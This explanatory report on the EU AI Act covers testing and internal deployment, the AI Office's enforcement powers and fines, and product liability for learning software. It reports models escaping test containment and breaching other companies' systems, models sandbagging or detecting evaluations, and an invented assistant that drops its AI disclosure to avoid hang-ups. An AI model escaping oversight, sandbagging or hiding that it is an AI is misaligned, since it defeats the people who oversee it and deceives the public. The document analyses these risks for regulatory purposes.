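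Developers also send a share of their existing users to a new version and compare the results, a method called *A/B testing*. If an assistant had ten million users in the EU and its developer sent even 1% of them to the new version, 100,000 people would be using it. Some developers ask users to opt in first.

For general-purpose models, the Commission's life-cycle rule, which treats everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as one model, may decide the A/B case. If the new version comes from the same pre-training run as the one already on sale, the developer has already released that model, and an exemption for work before release should no longer apply. If the new version has its own pre-training run, the developer can still argue that it is testing an unreleased model. For a high-risk system, the problem is that an A/B trial may amount to using a substantially modified system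 that nobody has reassessed.

In a private preview, the developer gives the new model to selected organisations. This is the practice closest to a release, especially if the organisations pay or use the model in their own business. Keeping the group small does little to help the developer argue that the model hasn't been released, because a first supply is enough for a release.

Schnurr explains that counting every outside test as a release would heavily burden developers that update their products every few weeks, while counting none would let a developer call almost any launch a test. Schnurr does not say which tests should count. The Code of Practice normally requires independent evaluators to test a systemic-risk model before release, so giving them access cannot in itself be a release. For other outsiders, the AI Office could ask whether they are mainly helping to examine the model or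 mainly using it to get something done.

### Models that never leave the company

Under Recital 97, a company that uses its own general-purpose model for purely internal processes should be exempt from the duties for model providers if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights.

Suppose a bank retrains an open model heavily enough to pass the one-third mark described earlier, but uses the result only to sort requests to its IT department. Under the recital, the bank would not have the duties of a model provider. If it later used the same model to help decide which customers' complaints to answer first, the exception would probably no longer apply. Schnurr points out that this can happen gradually, as a back-office tool comes to support a service that customers depend on.

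Under the recital, the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which remain subject to the relevant duties in every case. This matters most for a model that helps to build its successor. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, decides it is too expensive to sell, and uses it only internally to write training code and data for the next model. On the recital's wording, the developer must still evaluate the first model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft.

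However, a recital cannot extend the articles. Article 2(1)(a) applies the model rules to providers that place general-purpose models *on the market*, and this developer has not done so.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety lab Apollo Research, examines how the Act might still cover models used only inside the company. For AI *systems*, the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. A developer that connects its model to programming tools and lets its staff work with the resulting research agent has arguably put a system into service. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, so the duties for models would apply even if the developer never sold the model.

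This argument depends on where people use the agent. If the developer's engineers in Dublin work with it, it is being used in the EU, but if only engineers in San Francisco do, the developer could say that it is not. Pistillo also considers whether the Act could apply because a deployer is located in the EU or because people use the system's output there. On a very broad reading, training data that the agent wrote for a model later sold in Paris might count as output used in the EU. That reading would cover almost any AI tool that helped to make a European product, so a court would probably hesitate to accept it.

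The two research exemptions also seem unlikely to protect a developer that uses a model internally to build a better one. Article 2(6) covers scientific research, but the Act treats product-oriented research separately, and a company developing its next commercial model has more than a scientific purpose. Article 2(8) covers work done before a model is released. If that included internal use, a company could use a model for years and remain exempt by never selling it.

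Pistillo reconciles the provisions by reading the Act to exclude research and testing before staff start to use the model, but to cover internal use after that, unless the company developed the model specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. Pistillo still treats the question as open. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. The Act never expressly mentions internal deployment, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

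Pistillo's reading gives each exemption a separate purpose and fits the recital's concern about systemic risk. Its weakness is that it imposes heavy duties through a chain of definitions, when the legislators could have stated them in one sentence. If a court rejected this reading, the AI Office might not learn about the internal model until the company released the successor and reported how other AI systems had helped to build it.

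### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) reported that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, and that officials were in contact with them and considering a more formal follow-up. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

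OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The requests covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of released models (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026), and were not limited to these incidents. On 18 September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

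Another OpenAI incident, from May, came up that month. The company's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv called this a failure to report as the rules require, but noted that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

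On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement (European Commission). The panel then contributed to a second set of requests, sent specifically to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made these requests public on 14 October. According to the article, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

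The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. It had also asked what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, there was no report that proceedings had begun. An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

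### The argument that testing is exempt

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In remarks reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he also calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He thinks the legislators never foresaw such escapes.

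The Act's text gives this side good support. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and according to Euronews both incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release, as Zhang Ying notes in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the requests. On that reading, a model in testing is not yet legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not apply to it. The European Commission also says in its published answers that such activities before release are not subject to the Act.

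The limit for real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission's case, because it covers trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to enter other people's computers. A test in which the developer deliberately let an agent work on the open internet would fit the definition better.

A practical objection to applying the Act is that it could discourage the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, which includes cybersecurity tests. If companies risked a fine whenever such a test went wrong, they might test less or make the tests too mild to reveal anything. The Commission could reduce this risk by penalising poor containment rather than the testing itself, but companies would need to know in advance how much containment is enough.

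### The argument that the Act applies

Article 55 supports applying the Act to unreleased models, because the systemic risks it requires developers to assess and reduce include those that come from *developing* a model. Asked about the incidents in September, the Commission told Soares that these duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, also covers development before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can also arise before training starts, so it already binds developers of unreleased models.

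Defenders of the exemption can answer that the word "development" still serves a purpose even if it doesn't cover unreleased models. For example, a company might fail to notice during training that someone had tampered with its data, and the danger would appear only after release. The Code cannot resolve the question either, because it adds no obligations to those in the Act.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

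The comparison explains why a regulator would want to step in, but the Act has no rule on accidental release. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. In December, Bloomberg's sources described a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would depend on what the company did or neglected to do before the escape, so the Commission would not have to treat the escape as placing the model on the market.

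Much may depend on which pre-training run each model came from, which the public accounts leave unclear. If a model in the tests was a later version of one that the company already sold in Europe, the life-cycle rule would make it part of a released model. Article 2(8) would then no longer exempt it, and the Commission could apply Article 55 without relying on any theory about escapes. That would be the Commission's strongest case, although the rule comes from non-binding guidelines and the companies could challenge it in court. The exemption is much harder to overcome for a model with a new pre-training run.

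Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers it needs. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but that the requirement may not cover future incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks experts have not agreed on what powers the AI Office has before a model is released, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market.

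One possible compromise is to make the duties enforceable at release but have them cover what the developer did earlier. A company that released a model after it had escaped from a test would then have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks of developing it, but a company that scrapped the model would not. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, raises a related problem with market restrictions: a provider can say that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. The weak containment that allowed the first escape might still be in place.

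The choice between these arguments matters even more for models that help to build their successors. If the Act applied only after an escape, the AI Office could do nothing about an internal model that never escaped but weakened its successor's safety training. Under the broader reading of Article 55, the developer would have to look for that danger while the successor was being developed.

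## Who enforces the Act, and with what powers?

The Commission is using its powers over general-purpose models for the first time, in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, but national authorities supervise most AI systems, including the hiring tool in the running example. Which regulator supervises a system often depends on who built the model inside it, so a company that changes the model may come under a different regulator.

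### Who supervises what

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and Article 88 requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Each member state names market surveillance authorities, often existing regulators, to enforce the rules for AI systems. Financial supervisors cover the AI that banks use for lending, and product regulators cover AI in the products they already oversee. Data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, cover AI for policing, migration and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

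In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves that category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

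Some same-company systems stay with national authorities:

- AI related to regulated products, such as medical devices;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by police and border authorities, or by financial institutions for their financial services;
- AI for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to the very large platforms. As Article 75 is worded, the AI Office would supervise even a medical AI feature if a company built it into one of these platforms.

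The AI Office's sole responsibility covers providers and any deployers in the same corporate group. National authorities supervise all other deployers. The table shows how these rules apply to a chatbot, a hiring tool and a medical device.

| System | Who supervises its provider? | Who supervises an outside customer that uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sold by the company that developed its model | AI Office | National authority |
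| Chatbot built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring tool built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring tool sold by the company that developed its model | AI Office | National authority |
| Hiring tool built into a very large professional network | AI Office | National authority |
| Medical device that reads scans, whoever developed its model | National authority, normally the one for medical devices | National authority |

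In every row, the AI Office also supervises the general-purpose model, if there is one.

Suppose the software company stops paying for another developer's model and trains its own general-purpose model for the hiring tool. The AI Office then takes over supervision from the national authority, although the supermarket sees the same product. Supervision can also move from the AI Office to the national authority if an employer turns a developer's chat assistant into a hiring tool and becomes its provider, because the model and the system then come from different companies.

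The split also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. If the hiring tool starts to rank older applicants lower, the fault may lie in the software, the supermarket's settings or an update to the model. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask for an investigation, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will open one.

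### What can the Commission do about a model?

The powers over models are in Articles 88 to 94 and already apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says these powers cover models before release, but whether they do depends on the unsettled dispute over testing.

The Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Act mentions access through a programming interface (the connection that ordinary business customers use) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further and lets the Commission demand the model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect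 and change the model's internal state during a conversation. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined. Oddly, the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the text sets no such condition for ordering the model's withdrawal. In practice, a court would expect good evidence for such a drastic step.

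In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. It can do this only before it opens formal proceedings.

Articles 88 to 94 do not expressly give the Commission the power to enter a model developer's offices. It does have that power for systems that the AI Office supervises, so it could inspect the offices of a company that makes a chat assistant, but not those of a company that only sells access to a model.

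### What can regulators do about a system?

National authorities can demand the documentation and data behind a high-risk system. They can see its source code only if they need the code to check compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. If an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.

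If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days for a banned practice. If no one objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must also take suitable steps. If there is a dispute, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

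Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act sets out two further powers that are useful when systems change. An authority can re-examine a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk, which could reveal that CV-sorting software has started to profile applicants. It can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. If the hiring tool stayed within its approved plan for updates but harmed applicants, the authority could order the company to remove the danger.

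For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority and some additional ones under Articles 75a to 75d. It can order a company to explain its system and to preserve data and documents. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot decide whether it is necessary. If a company's engineers and servers are all in California, officials can inspect little in the EU, so orders for access and explanations matter more.

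### An invented example: from suspicion to court

Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion sells an assistant, built on its own model, that makes phone calls for its users. The Act already requires the assistant to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The assistant also saves notes about which opening sentences work best. Over several months it drops the announcement, because fewer people hang up without it.

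1. A restaurant owner who has taken dozens of these calls complains to the French authority. The authority does not supervise this company, so it sends the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter.
2. The AI Office asks the company for call records and the assistant's notes. The company may ignore a simple request, but must answer a formal decision. The office also orders it to preserve the notes and every later version of them.
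3. The records give reasonable grounds for suspicion. The office opens an investigation, informs the company and inspects its premises in Dublin.
4. The company offers to build the announcement into the phone software, where the assistant cannot remove it. The office can make this promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise, the facts change materially or the company gave wrong information.
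5. Suppose the office finds the offer inadequate. It sends the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can see the evidence, subject to the protection of business secrets, and reply.
6. The office decides that the company broke the Act, orders it to restore the announcement within a reasonable period and fines it. It must publish the main content of the decision.
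7. If the company misses the deadline, the office can impose a further penalty for every day of delay.
8. The company challenges the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

A binding commitment is probably the best outcome for a system that keeps changing, because it also covers future versions of the assistant, whereas a fine punishes only past behaviour.

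Cases about models follow a similar course. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. Outside lawyers and experts can see nearly the whole file under strict terms, but the developer's own staff see less. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. Each request for information restarts that period, generally up to a limit of ten years, which can be extended if a court case suspends the period. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, so a developer cannot rely indefinitely on a decision about an earlier version.

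### How large are the fines?

For large companies, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows these limits for the example company.

| Breach | Maximum fine | With turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| Most duties for AI systems, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
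| Wrong or misleading answers to regulators or notified bodies about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |
| Any relevant breach by a model provider, including wrong answers | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |

The fine for the missing announcement could therefore reach €600 million. The actual amount would depend on factors such as how many people the breach affected, how long it lasted, and whether the company cooperated or reported it. EU institutions face lower limits of €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

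For systems under the AI Office, daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For this company the calculation is:

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.74 million a day

After about 219 days, the daily penalties would exceed the maximum fine. (The Act's wording, "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", is clumsy. If the 5% applied to a full year's turnover, the penalty would be €1 billion a day, which the legislators can hardly have meant.)

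Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts for breaches concerning systems. A software company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000, rather than €15 million, for breaking the high-risk rules. Small mid-caps, which are slightly larger, get the same relief, except for banned practices. Article 101, which covers models, has no such reduction. If the software company modified a model heavily enough to become its provider, its maximum fine would rise to €15 million, although any fine must be proportionate.

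The Commission can fine a model provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider whose model changed itself could argue that the change was neither intended nor the result of negligence. This argument would be weak if the provider had let the model update itself without testing the results, but stronger if it had run good tests that missed the change. For AI systems, Article 99 does not require intent or negligence for a fine, but lists them as factors to weigh.

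Regulators can already impose fines for banned practices, breaches of the transparency duties and breaches by model providers. They cannot fine anyone for breaking the high-risk rules on hiring tools until those rules apply in December 2027.

### Why is change hard to police?

Suppose an authority requests the hiring tool's test results in March, evaluates them until May and orders a correction in June. The company retrains the tool monthly, so by then it has replaced the tested version three times. It might reply that the faulty version is no longer in use, and the authority would have to start again to check whether the new one is better. An order should therefore describe the required behaviour, such as a maximum gap between age groups, and not just name a version.

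An authority that receives a late complaint may also be unable to run the version that made the decision, because that version may no longer exist. No article expressly requires providers to keep a working copy of every version, and the AI Office's preservation orders help only once it has a reason to issue one.

Direct testing is also difficult because outside testers usually have short, limited access to a model and cannot see its internal workings, as Uuk (2026) points out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk wants evaluations long enough for testers to account for models that behave differently when they detect a test, but the adopted rules set no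 minimum length.

The Commission's broad access to models should help, because testers who can inspect a model's internal state have more evidence than its answers alone. Switching off the developer's logging also stops the company from adapting the model to the tests, although the model could still recognise a test by its content. If a system saves notes or learns from its users, the testers' own questions may change it, so they would need to test a separate copy and then check that the version in use still behaved the same way.

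### Do regulators have enough people and expertise?

The AI Office has to supervise the developers of general-purpose models, the assistants those developers make, and the AI inside the largest online platforms. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the recitals that the Office needs enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But in the binding text they promise only "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, and set no minimum staff number.

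Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office can recover its costs from companies it finds in breach. That money will not pay for hiring experts in advance, and the provision covers systems, not models. The office can also bring in outside specialists and, if their employers agree, investigators from national authorities.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Omnibus acknowledges that some were late but doesn't say how many or which ones. The bans and transparency duties apply in every member state regardless, so people in a country without a working authority have rights under the Act that nobody there can enforce.

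The scientific panel provides some technical expertise. It can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or has reached the level of systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. Member states can also consult the panel, though they may have to pay for the advice.

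The Commission needs no further selection procedure to appoint panel members to test models. It must consider each appointed expert's ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare any interests. Uuk notes that the EU's medicines agency looks back three years and its food safety agency five. Strict rules would be hard to apply immediately because many of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies that make them. Uuk therefore proposes letting industry staff move freely into testing until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. Under this proposal, testers would also have to wait 12 months before taking a job with a developer, so that they could not hope to get one by writing a favourable report. The adopted rules contain no such waiting period.

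### What do critics and businesses think of the procedure?

The Commission published draft procedural rules for models in March 2026 and adopted them on 20 July. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had sent the Commission Uuk's comments in April. The institute supported the broad access, the interim measures and the power to switch off logging, and asked for several changes.

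The final text requires experts to declare their interests and allows the Commission to dismiss one who is no longer independent, both of which Uuk had asked for. It still does not expressly allow interim measures after proceedings begin or require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations. Article 101 and the new rules both mention daily penalties for model providers, but neither says when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be. A provider could reasonably challenge such a penalty in court, so the Commission may have to rely on ordinary fines, which put less pressure on a company to end a breach quickly.

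Companies that use AI have reacted calmly. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) calls the draft a "well-structured procedural framework". But the association's members use these models in insurance and pensions rather than building them, so they would mostly benefit from closer supervision. CMS, a law firm that advises businesses, points out how extensive the Commission's access could be.

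Developers have good reason to worry about extra copies of a model's parameters, which are among their most valuable secrets, because each copy is another opportunity for theft. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, but the rules set no specific standard. The Commission could reduce the risk by testing on the developer's own computers wherever possible.

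A separate draft on the AI Office's proceedings about systems fills in details that the Omnibus left open, such as access to the case file and the time limits for fines. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, Uuk and Andrš broadly support both sets of rules. They ask for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for time limits that treat the parties equally.

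### Complaints and the right to an explanation

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants do not have to prove personal harm, so a trade union or a journalist could complain as well as a rejected applicant. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have stronger powers. They can obtain a system's documents through the market surveillance authority and, if those are not enough, ask that authority to arrange tests of the system.

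Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The software company could do so if an update broke its hiring tool and the developer refused to explain what had changed. But Uuk warns that these companies often depend on the developer they would be accusing, and that the developer could retaliate by raising prices or by restricting or cutting off access. Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default, but the adopted rules protect confidential information in general and do not mention complainants' names.

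Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a supermarket used a hiring tool to reject an applicant, the applicant could ask the supermarket, not the software company, what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right will have no practical effect for hiring tools until December 2027.

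The supermarket has to explain the decision it originally made. If the tool has changed since, running the same CV through the current version could give a different score and a misleading reason, so the supermarket would need its records of the original ranking. But it need not keep its logs for more than six months, and Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting or providing an explanation. Applicants should therefore ask early. Article 99 does not list a refusal to explain among the breaches with an EU-wide maximum fine, so each member state sets its own penalty.

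### When will the EU review these arrangements?

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the list of high-risk uses or the list of banned practices. By 2 August 2028, it must report on whether supervision works and whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must then carry out a wider review of the Act by August 2029 and assess the Act's enforcement by August 2031, considering each time whether the EU needs a separate agency.

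The legislators delayed the high-risk rules but not these dates. When the report is due in August 2028, the rules for hiring tools will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI in regulated products will start that same day. The Commission will have several years of experience with models, but very little evidence of how national authorities handle high-risk systems that change after release. Article 112 does not list such systems as a topic for review, although it requires the Commission to take new technology into account when it proposes amendments.

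## How do other product laws treat software that changes, and who pays for harm?

Someone injured by an AI system receives nothing from a fine under the AI Act, and the Act gives them no right to compensation. They need another law for that. The most important new one is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a law from 1985 and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products released after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave a date one day later, which the EU corrected in May.)

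### Which software, and which kinds of harm?

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The new directive covers it whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) add that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A general-purpose model inside the system would probably be a component, so its developer could be liable too. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that software.

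The recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer whose chat assistant gave dangerous medical advice might argue that the advice was only information. That argument is weak because the assistant is software that generates the advice, but courts will have to decide.

The directive covers only certain harm:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
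- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The directive does not cover discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial losses on their own, so an applicant whom the hiring tool unfairly ranks last cannot use it to recover lost wages. They would have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer, or on data protection law.

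Only people can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses caused by OpenAI's escaped agents. A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that it never released the product or put it into service. The directive therefore offers little help to people harmed by a model that escapes from a test.

### When is a product that learns defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other connected products. In the earlier hospital example, the maker of the ward monitor could not simply blame the recalibrated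 risk scores if it should have expected such changes.

A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, and manufacturers must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the developer of a general assistant may avoid the high-risk class by clearly excluding high-risk uses. If the assistant carried out an excluded task and injured someone, the exclusion would not settle whether the assistant was defective.

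Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the sale. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so most providers of online AI systems will never lose it. The same rule covers missing safety updates, so a company may have to pay if the lack of one makes its product dangerous, even though the directive does not require it to issue any. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an available update.

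Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which includes the whole period of the manufacturer's control. A company might persuade a court that nobody could have predicted what its system would learn, but it would also have to show that nobody could have detected the behaviour afterwards. Good monitoring methods therefore make this defence harder to use.

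### An invented example: a robot lawnmower that stops stopping

Suppose a family buys a robot lawnmower in March 2027. It detects obstacles with a camera, and its software learns from use. Whenever the mower stops and the owner restarts it, the software treats the stop as a mistake. Most of these stops are for leaves and toys, so the mower gradually stops less often. In April 2028 it runs over a neighbour's foot.

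The neighbour must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. If the neighbour presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and update records. It can also require the manufacturer to organise the evidence so that the neighbour can understand it.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the mower breaks a safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Driving over a foot probably qualifies as an obvious malfunction.
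3. Once the neighbour has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury, because such a defect typically causes injuries of this kind.
4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the learning software works.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the neighbour had reached under the mower to free a stuck ball. But if the manufacturer could still send updates, it cannot escape liability by proving that the mower worked perfectly in March 2027.

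The case is harder if the mower learns entirely offline and the manufacturer cannot update it. The manufacturer could then argue that the defect arose after it no longer controlled the mower. The neighbour's best answer is that the mower was already defective when sold, because its designers let it learn to ignore obstacles. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports this answer.

| Possible defendant | When the neighbour can claim under the directive |
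|---|---|
| Mower's manufacturer | If the mower was defective |
| Supplier of the camera software | If that software was defective and made the mower defective |
| Importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Business that substantially altered the mower without the manufacturer's consent and then resold it | If the mower was defective, unless the business proves that the fault was in a part its alteration did not affect |
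| Shop | If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Family that owns the mower | Not under the directive, though national negligence law may apply |

If several companies are liable, the neighbour can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the neighbour by contract. It would still have to pay in full if its defective security let a hacker poison the mower's training data.

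An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and the recitals say that continuous learning can amount to one. But a modification that happens through hundreds of small adjustments is hard to date.

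The same principle matters for older products. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring a product released before the deadline under the new rules. A minor update should not be enough, because the directive treats only substantially modified products as new. The directive uses product-safety law's test for substantial modification where one exists. A high-risk AI system that changes only as its provider planned would therefore probably still count as an old product, although its provider would still be liable for defects under whichever law applied.

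### Are national laws ready?

The EU Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had published a draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

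If a country misses the deadline, the neighbour generally cannot rely on the directive against the mower's manufacturer, because a directive binds states, not private companies. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but some old rules may not allow this.

National laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to harmonise them. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft leaves it out. If a system caused harm because it learned something unforeseeable, a Finnish victim would therefore have a stronger claim than a German one. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for helping victims who struggle with technical proof, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

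### The liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim that someone's fault, rather than a defective product, caused their loss. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

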